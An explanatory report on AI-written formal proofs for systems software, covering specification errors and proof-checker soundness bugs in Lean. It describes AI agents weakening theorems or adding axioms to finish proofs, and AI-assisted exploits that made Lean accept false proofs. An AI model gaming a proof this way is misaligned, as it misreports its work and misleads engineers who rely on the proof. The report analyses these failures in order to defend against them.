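The Sydney group behind seL4 has built an operating system, LionsOS, from components small enough to verify. Its Ethernet driver only translates between the network card's format and a standard queue in shared memory. A separate component shares the card among programs, and others copy data between programs that must not share memory. Each component has a single thread and handles one event at a time, so a proof about it doesn't have to cover different orderings of its steps. Designers fix the components and their connections before the system starts. If proof length grows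 with the square of specification length, dividing a system saves the most proof work when the components are small and have simple interfaces.

The same group developed Pancake, a language for writing drivers. The C standard leaves the effect of some operations undefined, which complicates proofs about C code. Pancake has fewer features than C and a precisely defined meaning, and its compiler is proved to produce machine code that behaves as the source code does. To prove a driver correct, the group translates it into the input language of Viper, a tool that uses automatic solvers for most of the reasoning. The group has verified an Ethernet driver this way. The result depends on the translation and the solvers being correct, as well as on the compiler's proof.

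Galois has instead used CN, which checks annotated C, for a driver proof. A manufacturer with many C drivers could keep them and add annotations, whereas Pancake would require rewriting them.

Both methods need a model of the device, which engineers can write from the manufacturer's datasheet or derive from the hardware design. Suppose the datasheet states that reading a status register clears it, but on the chip the clearing takes a few clock cycles. A driver that reads the register twice in quick succession will then count one event as two, even though a proof based on the datasheet would rule that out. A model derived from the circuit design would include the delay. However, manufacturers rarely publish those designs, and a full circuit contains far more detail than a driver proof can use, so somebody has to simplify it and justify the simplification. Language models could quickly draft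 device models from datasheets, but they would copy the datasheets' errors. Testing against real hardware catches some of these errors, as it did for xv6.

HAMR, from Kansas State University, works at the level of whole systems. An engineer writes a model that describes the components, their connections and their contracts (what each component assumes and guarantees). HAMR then generates the code that connects the components on seL4 and an outline of each component that includes its contract. The AI agents that John Hatcliff described at the seL4 Summit work within this structure. Because HAMR generates the connections, an agent filling in one component has little room to disturb another.

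### Turning fuzz tests into proofs

The largest AI-written proofs so far are about ordinary libraries unrelated to seL4. Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source Libraries*, describes how Anthropic and the formal-methods company Theorem worked from OSS-Fuzz, Google's project for fuzzing open-source software. A fuzzer runs a program on huge numbers of partly random inputs and watches for crashes. Each test uses a short piece of code, called a harness, to pass the input to part of the library. A harness for an XML library might pass the input to the parser and then release the memory the parser used.

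A fuzzer can test only a sample of a program's possible inputs. The number of possible inputs under 64 megabytes has more than 150 million digits, and a bug may appear on very few of them. Anthropic and Theorem therefore turned each fuzz test into a theorem. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the theorem is that the program exits normally on every input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion (a check that a programmer wrote into the code).

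The method avoids much of the work of writing specifications. According to a Russian news report, OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), software automatically converted the existing tests into formal statements, and Claude then wrote the proofs in Rocq. As in the xv6 project, the proofs are about compiled machine code for RISC-V processors, so nobody has to rewrite a library in a language designed for verification. Anthropic lists Nickolai Zeldovich, who co-led the xv6 project, among the authors.

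The proofs total about 180 million lines, roughly 1,100 times as many as people wrote for seL4's original proof. OpenNET reports about 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 instructions, or about 33 lines per instruction. As with xv6, line count is a poor measure of difficulty. A no-crash proof needs only the invariants that keep each memory access and assertion safe.

Claude also found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed and prepared fixes for them. They included logic errors and a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used XML parser. The overflow should interest substation engineers, who exchange configuration files in an XML format.

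Two smaller experiments proved more than the absence of crashes. In one, Claude proved that the Linux kernel's code for zlib, a compression format, follows the published standard. In the other, it wrote an interpreter for part of Python and proved that the interpreter follows a formal description of the language. To test the description, the researchers ran more than 1.7 million random programs on both the new interpreter and the standard one. The results matched in 99.95% of cases, and the roughly 850 differences were all known edge cases.

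The no-crash theorems have several limits:

- **Entry points.** There are 239 for 123 libraries, or about two each. A program that calls other functions, or the same ones in a different order, may be outside the theorem.
- **Threads.** The proofs don't cover faults that arise when several threads run at once.
- **Linking.** Each proof covers a program with the library built in. Most real programs load libraries separately when they start.
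- **Processors.** The theorems concern RISC-V, while most people run these libraries on Intel-compatible (x86) or Arm processors.
- **Hardware.** The processor has to behave as the model describes.

*Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) gives an idea of how much harder x86 is. The security firm Zellic and its partner V12 started in mid-September 2026 and by the end of October had proved a theorem about a complete Linux program on x86. The program uses glibc, the standard C library on most Linux systems, whereas Anthropic and Theorem used the much simpler musl. One glibc function that compares two pieces of text has 316 instructions and 45 jumps because it is hand-tuned for recent processors, while the musl version for RISC-V has 14 and 4. Before a simple program reaches its own code, glibc on x86 runs about ten times as many distinct instructions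 as musl on RISC-V.

Zellic's theorem covers every run from start to exit, including memory allocation, input and output. It guarantees a specified ending only for runs that get past glibc's start-up code, because it does not rule out a crash there. It also assumes the specific processor in Zellic's test machine and that nothing outside the program interferes with it. Even with expert guidance and current models, a new processor family evidently needs considerable groundwork before anyone can prove large numbers of libraries correct.

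### What the proofs cost

Language models are priced by the token, a fragment of text a few characters long. If a line of proof takes ten tokens and the price is $25 per million output tokens, writing all 180 million lines once would cost roughly $45,000, or about $370 per library. Agents also use tokens to read files, reason and make attempts that fail, so the true cost was probably many times higher. If it was a hundred times higher, each library cost about $37,000, or a quarter of a person-year at the rate implied by seL4's costs.

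Sun, Fong and colleagues (2026), in *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries*, used their system, CryptoProver, to produce a new proof of Curve25519-dalek, a Rust library for the arithmetic behind many encrypted connections. The proof took 11.4 hours, at a recorded cost of $466.99. The library's developers had needed three people for five months to produce theirs. At seL4's rate, those 15 person-months come to about $174,000, roughly 370 times what CryptoProver's proof cost.

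The comparison favors the AI system, because Sun and colleagues gave it the contracts for the library's public functions and a trusted collection of mathematical facts. But CryptoProver did find the internal specifications, which are the conditions each helper function must meet for the public ones to work. These play much the same role as the intermediate lemmas that people supplied in the tests on seL4. The earlier proof might have helped the model, but that can't explain a second result in the same study, in which CryptoProver verified an implementation of the ChaCha20 cipher that nobody had verified before. It didn't change the executable code in either case.

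A program can implement a protocol incorrectly even when its cryptographic functions are correct. Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of 'High-Assurance' Cryptography* (2026) reports four problems in libraries from Cryspen, a company that specialises in verified cryptography. One concerns a protocol in which two parties agree on a secret key by exchanging points on a curve. An attacker can send certain points that make the result zero whatever the other party's private key is. The protocol's standard requires programs to check for this and stop, but Cryspen's hpke-rs library did not. A proof that the curve arithmetic is right would not expose the omission, because zero is the correct result for those points. Cryspen's *The strengths and limits of formal verification* responds that verification eliminates whole classes of bugs from large parts of a codebase and lets reviewers concentrate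 on the unverified parts, but the missing check shows that reviewers have to know which parts are unverified.

### Signal's protocol, proved down to machine code

Google DeepMind went after that kind of gap in November 2026. Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, proved security properties of an entire protocol and connected them to the compiled code. The protocol belongs to the messaging app Signal, and the code to libsignal, its reference implementation. They proved four properties:

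- **Handshake secrecy.** An eavesdropper can't learn the key that two people agree on when they start a conversation.
- **Authentication.** Each person is really talking to the other.
- **Forward secrecy.** Someone who steals today's keys can't read earlier messages.
- **Post-compromise security.** After a theft of keys, the conversation becomes secure again once the two people have exchanged fresh ones.

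The system divides the work among several agents. One drafts specifications in Lean under human guidance. Others write proofs without human help, and the system accepts a proof only if Lean's proof checker confirms it against the approved specification. This prevents an agent from quietly weakening the theorem to finish a hard proof, as the compiler agent did in Paraskevopoulou's project.

Like seL4's, the proof has layers. The top layer contains two kinds of proof about the protocol. Symbolic proofs assume that encryption can't be broken without the right key, and cover every way an attacker could combine, replay or redirect messages. Computational proofs model the attacker as a program with limited time and bound its chance of success. The agents' lower-level proofs connect the protocol to the machine instructions of a 64-bit Arm program. Chaudhuri and colleagues say theirs are the first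 proofs to connect such guarantees to the unmodified code of a widely used implementation.

The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of Lean, though DeepMind's announcement, *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026), gives the figure as "over three million". The trusted base includes about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor description. That is only 0.4% of the total, but it's more than five times as long as seL4's specification, and an error there could make the theorem worthless. The processor description is reusable, so later projects on the same type of processor would have less to review.

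Schock (2026), in a German news article also titled *AlphaProof Code*, reports that the process took four weeks and that people had to review only about 1% of the code. He also reports that DeepMind put two previously fixed bugs back into a separate copy of the code, and that in both cases the system produced a machine-checked proof that the copy was insecure. This is good evidence that the specification rules out at least those two bugs, because a vague specification would have let the agents prove the faulty copies correct.

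According to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026), the theorem covers a small test program that uses libsignal for one-to-one sessions and messages. It doesn't cover the Signal app itself, so a flaw there could still leak a message after libsignal has decrypted it.

### What would carry over to a control device

The two large projects prove different kinds of things:

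| | Anthropic and Theorem | Chaudhuri and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 239 test programs for 123 libraries | One test program for Signal messaging |
| Property | No crash on any input under 64 MB | Four security properties of the protocol |
| Origin of the specification | Existing fuzz tests | An agent's drafts, with human guidance and approval |
| Processor | RISC-V | 64-bit Arm |
| Proof | About 180 million lines of Rocq | About 6.5 million lines of Lean |

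A manufacturer of substation controllers benefits soonest from the bug fixes. Firmware often includes the same open-source libraries for XML, compression and encryption, and a correction to libexpat's source code works on any processor. The proofs are harder to reuse on other processors, because each one is about a particular RISC-V program, and the Arm version of the same library consists of different instructions.

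The fuzz-test method would suit the code that decodes network messages. Attackers can reach this code directly, and most of its dangerous bugs are memory errors. Messages are also short. In Modbus/TCP, a common industrial protocol, they are at most 260 bytes long. A manufacturer that already fuzzes its decoder has most of the specification needed for a proof.

But a fuzz test usually starts fresh, handles one input and exits, while a controller may run for years and keep state between messages. The manufacturer would need to prove that handling any message preserves some invariant, and that no message can cause a crash while the invariant holds. Together, these proofs would cover any number of messages. As in a kernel proof, a person or an AI agent has to find the invariant.

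Covering interrupts and devices would take the work further from what Anthropic and Theorem did, because firmware reads registers that can change without it writing to them, and an interrupt can arrive between any two instructions. The xv6 proof covers both, so agents can write such proofs, at least with two experts directing them. Many small controllers also use 32-bit processors, which none of these projects has modeled.

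AlphaProof Code's approach applies most directly to remote access. A manufacturer might want to prove that only an authenticated engineer can change the breaker's settings, and that nobody can record a valid command and replay it later. These are properties of a protocol and its implementation, much like Signal's. The manufacturer would first have to specify its own protocol, and industrial protocols have many optional features.

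Even then, it would have to test the device against other manufacturers' equipment. If a specification misstates the standard, a controller proved to meet that specification can reject every message from a correctly built one. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), which describes security software that AI agents wrote in Ada/SPARK, combines proofs with three kinds of test. Standard test vectors check exact outputs for known inputs, and timing tests look for leaks of secrets. The third kind runs the software against independent programs such as OpenSSL and OpenSSH, and is the only one that checks how the software behaves in a real exchange.

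None of the large AI proofs covers deadlines. For the chain from sensor to breaker, a manufacturer would need an upper limit on how long each component's code takes to run. That limit depends on caches and other hardware details that the processor models leave out. The manufacturer would therefore have to get the figures of 5, 10 and 2 milliseconds from separate timing analysis or from measurement.

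## Writing the right specification

Before an agent can prove that a protection program opens the breaker in time when there is too much current, someone has to define "in time" and "too much current". A proof checker can't verify that those definitions are right. A specification can be too weak, so dangerous programs satisfy it. It can require the wrong behaviour, so a valid proof guarantees something nobody wanted. Or it can depend on a model of the hardware or surroundings that doesn't match reality. Language models have made proofs much cheaper, but in tests published in 2026 they still got many specifications wrong.

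### A breaker rule that a useless program satisfies

Suppose the limit on a line is 1,000 amperes. Tripping the breaker unnecessarily cuts off customers, so an engineer starts with a rule against it. Let r(t) be the reading that the program receives at time t, measured in milliseconds, and let open(t) be a request to open the breaker at time t.

**No needless trips:** if open(t), then r(s) > 1,000 for some s between t − 10 and t.

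This looks sensible, but a program that never opens the breaker satisfies it, because the "if" part is never true. An agent could prove that program correct in a few lines. The engineer has to add a second rule:

**No missed trips:** if r(t) > 1,000, then open(s) for some s between t and t + 10.

Now the useless program violates the specification as soon as a reading of 8,000 arrives. The engineer still needs the first rule, since a program that constantly requests openings would satisfy the second. Without the second rule's deadline, a program could wait an hour before requesting an opening and still comply.

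Even both rules together can require the wrong behaviour. Substations measure large currents through a transformer that scales them down, for instance by a factor of 200, so 8,000 amperes in the line become 40 at the controller. If the engineer forgets to convert the limit from 1,000 to 5, no realistic reading will exceed it, and the program that never trips will again satisfy both rules.

Even with the right limit, the second rule requires a trip after a single high reading. Switching on a large power transformer causes a brief surge of current, so a program that follows the rule exactly would cut the power every time. The engineer probably wanted a trip only after the current had stayed high for a set period.

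The model of the surroundings can also be wrong. The sensor-to-breaker proof assumed that readings were within 1% of the true current. In a severe fault, the iron core of the measuring transformer can saturate, which makes the readings far too low. The program could then respond correctly to every reading and still trip the breaker too late. Someone has to know about saturation and allow for it, because further proofs about the program wouldn't correct the assumption about its readings.

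### What seL4's proofs assume

The seL4 developers' *What the Proofs Assume* lists what must be true for their theorems to apply to a real machine. Heiser adds that the proofs cover only one processor core.

| Assumed or left out | Details |
|---|---|
| Assembly code | About 340 lines on Arm, mainly for entering and leaving the kernel and for controlling hardware |
| Start-up code | About 1,200 lines; the proofs begin once the kernel is in memory and in a consistent state |
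| Hardware | The processor, its caches and its address translation work as the model predicts, without faults or tampering |
| Devices that access memory directly | Either the system has none or they behave properly |
| Timing | The confidentiality proof doesn't cover secrets that leak through how long operations take |
| Multicore | Work on a proof for several cores is still in progress |

The assumption about devices affects the substation's Ethernet driver. Page tables stop the driver itself from changing the protection program's memory, but many network cards write to memory directly. An attacker who controls the driver could tell the card to overwrite the protection program or the kernel. The designer therefore has to verify the driver or use an IOMMU, a hardware unit that restricts which memory each device can reach. On some processors, a driver can also halt the whole system by writing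 to a device register that is meant to be read-only.

A less obvious assumption concerns the kernel's own memory accesses. These go through page tables, which the proof's model of execution simplifies. The team proved conditions that justify the simplification, but the proof assistant didn't check that they had included every condition needed. The developers acknowledge that this leaves room for human error.

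These assumptions have caused problems. The seL4 project has found small defects in every class of unverified code, even in verified configurations. The defects involved start-up code and assumptions about hardware and the compiler. An operator can also lose the guarantees by choosing the wrong build. Andronick warns in *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?* that downloading seL4 doesn't necessarily give someone a verified kernel, because the proofs don't cover every configuration.

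The developers argue that a short, explicit list lets reviewers concentrate on a few small pieces instead of thousands of lines. Some items could also disappear, because the xv6 proof covers start-up, several cores and a disk controller.

### Why cheaper proofs make this more important

People who wrote proofs by hand spent years working with each specification, and failed proofs exposed many of its mistakes, as happened with seL4. If an agent handles the failed proofs, people may never examine the specification that closely.

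Keles describes a similar change in how outsiders judge verified software. They used to assume that a "verified" system had meaningful theorems, because experts had staked their reputations on it and other researchers had reviewed and built on it. Keles guesses that AI has increased the amount of "formally verified software" perhaps a thousandfold, which leaves far more theorems than experts can review. He wants people to stop using the phrase and instead name the properties they have proved.

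He also compares proofs with bug reports, which anyone can reproduce because each concerns one case. A theorem covers every case, so a single mistake in a definition can make it worthless. Proving properties of compiled code removes the compiler and the programming language from the trusted base, but someone still has to validate the models of the processor and the operating system.

Agents can also finish a proof by weakening the theorem, as the one working on the CertiCoq compiler did. Tolmach and Klaus describe a less obvious case, in which a tool had to formalise the false algebra step "3ˣ = 5, so 3ˣ⁺² = 51" (the correct answer is 45). The tool declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so any conclusion follows from that assumption, including the false one. The breaker rule with the unconverted limit fails in much the same way.

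Models can also misdescribe the code. In a benchmark that Tolmach and Klaus cite, researchers asked Claude to describe how the database etcd implements Raft, a method for keeping copies of data in agreement. Claude essentially reproduced the description in the original Raft paper, which passed every check but bore little resemblance to etcd's code. Across leading models, the descriptions scored nearly 100% for syntax but only about 46% for agreement with the real code. Mechanical translation is safer because engineers can correct a faulty translation rule once and fix the error for every program.

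### Proving and testing the specification itself

Heiser accepts that nobody can prove a specification has every property people expect, because expectations are informal. But people can prove particular properties, as the seL4 team did for integrity, confidentiality and availability. A breaker's designer could do the same on a small scale by proving that at least one reading within the sensor's range requires a trip. If the sensor's output can't exceed 100, that proof fails for a trip limit of 1,000, which exposes the unit error.

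Engineers can also test a specification against examples. The seL4 developers still test verified code, partly to confirm that the kernel's interface does what they intended. A manufacturer could use recordings of past faults, each labelled with the right response. The specification should accept that response and reject wrong ones, such as leaving the breaker closed at 8,000 amperes. If the tests included only right responses, the first breaker rule would pass them all.

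In *Verus-SpecGym*, Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026) measured how much such negative cases matter. They asked AI agents to turn 581 programming-competition problems into specifications for Verus, a verifier for Rust, and made the specifications executable so they could test them. Many of the test cases came from competitors who had tried to break each other's programs. GPT-5.3-Codex appeared to succeed on 77% of the problems when the tests included only valid inputs and correct outputs, but on 58% when they also included invalid inputs and wrong outputs.

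Existing test suites can also help catch flawed specifications. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) reports cases in which Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a specification that was too weak, the verifier accepted the program, and the programmers' original tests revealed the problem.

Tests can only sample behaviour, so they can miss errors in a specification. In *VerusEval*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) made 943 small changes to specifications that matched their references, such as deleting a condition or replacing n > 0 with n ≥ 0. Their test suites caught 82% of the changes. One deletion allowed inputs with n = 0, but the tests missed it because every invalid test input also broke another condition.

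Specifications derived from fuzz tests, like those that Anthropic and Theorem used, mostly rule out only crashes and failed assertions. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) notes that logic bugs, which break the implicit rules of how software should work, rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. For example, a protection program can run without crashing even if a logic bug keeps it from ever tripping.

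*Talk is Cheap, Logic is Hard* (2026) warns that a specification derived from the code itself may inherit the code's bugs. A published standard is a better source because it is independent of the code. Claude's proof about zlib in the Linux kernel used one, which OpenNET identifies as RFC 1950.

### Covering every legal use of a library

A fuzz test can also miss crashes, even after someone has proved it safe for every input. Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-QED*, give the example of a small library that reads data in chunks:

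1. A program opens a stream of 64 bytes and reads 40 of them.
2. It asks for another 40, although only 24 remain.
3. The library should shorten the request to 24. Because of a bug, it compares the request with the stream's total size instead of what is left, so it doesn't shorten it.
4. The library copies 40 bytes and reads 16 bytes past the end of the data.

The library's fuzz test opens a stream, reads once and closes it. The theorem that this test never crashes is true, but any program that reads twice can trigger the bug.

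Lim and colleagues propose replacing the fuzz test with what they call a verification harness. It interprets its input as a list of calls, of any length and in any order that the library's rules allow. In the example, a program may read only from an open stream and may not request more bytes than its buffer can hold. These rules prevent the harness from causing crashes by misusing the library. A proof that the harness never crashes then covers every program that uses the library properly.

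AI agents built harnesses for 29 of the libraries that Anthropic and Theorem had worked on, using the libraries' code and documentation. People reviewed the harnesses and didn't have to rewrite any. On average, the original fuzz tests used 22.1% of a library's functions, while the new harnesses used 89.3%. This measure doesn't show how many sequences of calls each harness covers, but the harnesses also exposed new bugs when the researchers used them for ordinary fuzzing.

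Nobody has yet proved these harnesses safe, which will be harder than proving the fuzz tests because an agent would have to find an invariant that holds after any number of calls. For the example library, the invariant would have to include that the reading position never passes the end of the data. A controller that processes messages for years poses the same problem.

People also need to review the harnesses, because a mistaken rule could exclude a legal sequence of calls, and the proof would then miss any bug that sequence triggers. Lim and colleagues left out the encryption libraries OpenSSL and Mbed TLS because each has more than 2,000 functions, and a harness for either would be too large for people to review properly. A manufacturer of network-connected controllers would want to cover such libraries.

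### How often models get specifications wrong

In the Verus-SpecGym tests, the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote specifications that passed every test for 77.8% of the problems. GPT-5.3-Codex did so for 57.8% and Claude Opus 4.6 for 51.1%, while three open-weight models stayed below 26%. Not all the failures came from misunderstanding the problem, since GPT-5.3-Codex wrote correct Python programs for 153 of 187 problems whose specifications it had got wrong.

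*Spec-Harness* (2026) describes a model-written specification that a verifier accepted. The program swaps a letter between upper and lower case and leaves other characters unchanged. For lower-case letters, the specification required only that the result be some capital letter, so "a" could become "Q". It also excluded inputs such as "+", which the program handles correctly. Someone would have to strengthen the requirement on outputs and loosen the restriction on inputs.

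Wang and colleagues studied 7,081 specifications that older models, including GPT-4o and Llama 4, had written along with proofs that Verus accepted. Only 42.3% passed all the further checks for trivial statements, failed tests and differences from a reference specification. A specification could fail these checks without being wrong, because some checks didn't finish and many of the apparent differences were failed attempts to prove that two specifications matched. About 24% of the total had a counterexample or were provably trivial, so the true error rate was probably between 24% and 58%.

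Even that range depends on the references being correct. Wang and colleagues flagged 61 of the benchmark's 762 references as suspicious, and their review found likely defects in 36 of them.

The results most relevant to kernels are better. Chang and Li (2026), in *BODHI*, gave models the code and an English description of system calls, the requests that programs make to a kernel. The calls came from Hyperkernel, and many versions of the code contained planted bugs, so a model that just copied the code's behaviour would fail. *OSVBench* (2025), which introduced the benchmark, reported a best score of 55.1%. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 74.7%, and 96.7% when Chang and Li added a 519-line guide to the prompt.

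The guide explains, for example, how Hyperkernel counts references to memory and how to write its page-table entries. Chang and Li developed it by studying the correct specifications, although they included only general rules. For a new kernel, experts would have to write such a guide without correct specifications to study, so 74.7% may be closer to what a model would achieve at first.

In one error that the guide corrected, Claude had used the address format of the processor's page tables for Hyperkernel's IOMMU entries, which use a different format. In a real system, an error like that could let a network card overwrite another program's memory. Of the eight failures that remained with the guide, five involved the same operation, which reclaims part of the table that routes interrupts from devices.

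If the kernel's code is correct, a mistake like this makes the proof fail, and someone has reason to investigate. If the same model had also written the code, it could have used the wrong format in both the specification and the code, and the proof would succeed.

Having a model review specifications helps, but not enough to replace human review. When GPT-5.3-Codex reviewed its own specifications, it approved 49 of the 191 that tests had shown to be wrong. The strongest models of late 2026 would probably do better on all of these tests, though no published study appears to have tried those models on kernel specifications.

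### Who could write and review a specification

In *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach (2026) describe how people and AI divided the work when their company verified parts of several cryptographic programs. AI handled routine arithmetic and case analysis, while engineers designed the specifications, found the invariants and chose the mathematical abstractions. The evidence is thin, consisting of two theorems that AI completed and some informal experiments, but the experts who directed the xv6 project did work similar to that of these engineers.

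A utility's protection engineers know when a breaker should trip, but few can read Isabelle or Lean. A manufacturer's programmers know which units the sensor driver uses. A proof engineer can write the formulas but may never have heard of a saturated measuring transformer. None of them alone is likely to catch every error in the breaker example.

They could work together through examples. A model could draft the rules and generate difficult cases, such as a reading of 1,001 amperes, a surge lasting one reading, or a fault that saturates the measuring transformer. The protection engineer would answer "trip" or "don't trip" without reading any logic, and the proof engineer would check that the formulas give the same answers.

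Expertise in building systems on seL4 is concentrated around one university. According to Heiser, most successful deployments have involved either the kernel's creators or companies that hired several of that university's graduates.

No one appears to have published the cost of a specification for an industrial controller, but seL4 offers a rough comparison. Its abstract specification cost about $42,000, at the $139,000 per person-year implied by the project's figures. The total is about $350,000 with the design and the Haskell program behind it included. A specification for one protection function should be much shorter.

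Reviewing a specification might cost less than writing one. If a specialist could carefully check 50 lines an hour, seL4's 4,900 lines of specification would take 98 hours, or about $7,700 at the same hourly cost. The 26,000 lines that people have to trust in the Signal proof would take 520 hours and cost about $41,000. Reviewers would have to repeat some of this work whenever the device or the relevant standard changed.

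A manufacturer could do most of the specification work once for all its customers. Each utility would still have to check its own settings, such as the current limit and the measuring transformer's ratio, because the manufacturer's proof would have to hold for any values a customer might enter.

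## Whether a machine-written proof can be trusted

Once a manufacturer has decided what its breaker program should do, an agent might deliver a proof several million lines long that nobody will read. The usual argument is that nobody needs to read it. Klaus and colleagues write that because Lean's proof checker examines every proof, "AI output cannot compromise soundness". A checker is sound if it accepts only theorems that follow from its axioms.

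A proof checker has a few axioms and a fixed set of rules. One rule, for example, allows it to conclude B from A and "if A then B". The checker accepts a theorem only if every step of the proof is an axiom or follows from earlier steps by a rule. If the axioms are true and the rules never lead from true statements to false ones, every accepted theorem is true, no matter who or what wrote the proof.

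The argument depends on three conditions: nobody has added axioms, the theorem is the one the buyer asked for, and the checker's software follows its rules. Agents have broken the first two in ordinary work, and in the summer of 2026 people using AI found several ways to make Lean's checker break its rules.

### Placeholders, axioms and oracles

A theorem's proof may contain no `sorry`, Isabelle's placeholder for a missing proof, and still depend on a theorem in another file that does. Isabelle tracks this by treating `sorry` as an oracle, a source of theorems that the proof checker accepts without checking. The command `thm_oracles` lists every oracle a theorem depends on, directly or through other theorems. Some oracles have legitimate uses. For example, the `eval` method turns a calculation into a program, runs it and accepts the answer, which is fast but means trusting a code generator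 and a compiler as well.

That list doesn't include axioms, so an Isabelle auditor has to search for those separately. Lean's `#print axioms` and Rocq's `Print Assumptions` show axioms and unfinished proofs. Output of this kind showed that the agent had added an axiom to get past a bug in xv6. One inconsistent axiom is enough to invalidate a whole project, because anything can be proved from a contradiction.

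The axiom lists don't show conditions written into the theorem itself, such as the water-tank project's safety requirements. They can also change for harmless reasons. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* (2026) describes an audit of the 26 Lean files behind one website's claims. Under the newest Lean release, eight theorems used an axiom that the site's pages had not listed. In a one-line example, the new release used a different library proof of the same fact, which relied on the axiom of choice.

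### Changed statements and definitions

An agent can also finish by proving a different theorem from the one intended. The wording may even stay the same, because a file can redefine something as basic as the plus sign. In *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not*, Sonny tested seven small Lean files that all built without errors, although only one proved what it appeared to prove. Three used misleading definitions or types and passed every automatic check, including a recheck by a separate checker. Listing the axioms used exposed two others. Only a separate recheck caught the last, which had bypassed the proof checker.

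A formal statement can differ from what its author meant even if it redefines nothing. In *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Karazoupis (2026) wrote a faulty version of Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. The faulty version in effect required, for each such number n, primes p and q with p + q − n = 0. Lean's subtraction on natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 + 3 − 20 equals 0, and the primes 3 and 3 satisfy the condition for every even n from 6 upwards. Six checkers correctly accepted the proof, because the faulty version is true. If a firmware specification used the same subtraction, the condition "space − length ≥ 0", meant to keep messages inside a buffer, would hold for a message of any length.

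One defence is to keep the agreed statement where the agent can't edit it. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* explains how Lean's Comparator tool does this. A person writes a trusted file containing the statement. Comparator builds the agent's proof in a sandbox, exports it as data with no runnable code, and compares the exported theorem with the trusted one. Rute (2025) had argued in Lean's public chat that a failure in such a tool should be treated as seriously as a fault in the proof checker. Comparator doesn't detect errors in the trusted file itself, and Karazoupis's file was wrong.

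### How Isabelle confines trust

Paulson (2026) explains in *Why is it all in the kernel?* that Isabelle's design goes back about half a century to Robin Milner's programming language ML. (The "kernel" in the title is the proof checker.) ML lets a programmer define a type of value that only one designated piece of code can create. In Isabelle, theorems are such a type, and the designated code has one function for each rule of logic. Tactics, Sledgehammer and an agent's scripts can call these functions in any order, but have no other way to make a theorem. A bug in a tactic can therefore make a proof fail, but can't produce a false theorem.

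The core stays small because Isabelle builds most of its features out of basic logic. When an engineer defines a recursive function, for instance to walk through a scheduler queue, Isabelle constructs the function from simpler principles and proves that it exists. Lean and Rocq have more of this machinery inside their checkers, and Paulson, one of Isabelle's creators, thinks some of their soundness bugs came from it. He is hardly neutral, but the Lean bugs of 2026 partly support his view.

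Trusting an Isabelle proof still means trusting a good deal outside the core. The parser and printer determine how a formula looks to a reader. The ML compiler and the hardware have to work correctly, and for seL4, so does the program that translates C into Isabelle's logic. Isabelle files can also contain ML programs, which run in the same process as the proof checker and could in principle corrupt its memory.

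Paulson acknowledges that people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle too. He thinks the related systems HOL Light and HOL4 are safer, and that Candle, a verified version of HOL Light, is the safest of all.

### Lean's faults in the summer of 2026

On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will always reach 1. Lean's official checker and nanoda, an independent checker written in Rust, both accepted the disproof, but it was invalid. De Moura, who created Lean, explains how it worked in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026).

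1. The proof declared a data type that made use of another type with a phantom parameter, one that the type's contents never mention.
2. To process the declaration, the official checker generated an auxiliary type. The phantom parameter disappeared from it, so the checker never examined the expression in that position.
3. The expression was ill-formed. Using it, the proof derived a contradiction, from which any statement follows.

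Lean normally catches such an expression before it reaches the proof checker. Kumar's proof avoided this by using a metaprogram (code that runs while Lean processes a file) to send the declaration directly to the checker.

Nanoda did examine the phantom parameter, but an unrelated bug let the ill-formed expression through. Nanoda's developers had fixed the bug a week earlier, so only an outdated version accepted the proof. Kumar believed the timing was a coincidence but couldn't rule out that the model had seen the nanoda bug report. Lean's developers pushed a fix an hour after receiving a reduced version of the exploit.

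There were other such faults that summer, both before and after this one. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), Patrick Hulin had found one with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, and the developers fixed it on 22 July. After the Collatz episode, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI used a cybersecurity model to find more programming mistakes in the checker. Nanoda caught all the mistakes that de Moura described on 1 August. A second postmortem, on 24 August, followed a wider hunt for soundness bugs. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026) lists the fixes released three days before that postmortem, including the four August fixes described below.

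| Fixed | Fault | Which separate check stops it |
|---|---|---|
| 22 July | A definition could contain a variable that nothing had introduced | Comparator |
| 28 July | The checker skipped a phantom parameter (the Collatz proof) | A current version of nanoda |
| 21 August | Answers about equality depended on the order of the questions | nanoda |
| 21 August | A test of whether an expression is a proposition could give the wrong answer | Probably lean4lean, another checker; nanoda accepted the false proof |
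| 21 August | A counter could overflow and corrupt memory | nanoda |
| 21 August | An old arithmetic library, GMP, made mistakes in rare cases | Checkers that don't use GMP |

The equality fault shows how small such a mistake can be. A proof checker constantly has to determine whether two expressions are equal by definition. Lean's test was conservative and sometimes failed to recognize equal expressions. To save time, the checker also grouped expressions it had already found equal. If it had matched a with b and b with c, it treated a and c as equal, even if comparing them directly would fail. An OpenAI agent wrote two different exploits that used this inconsistency to prove a contradiction.

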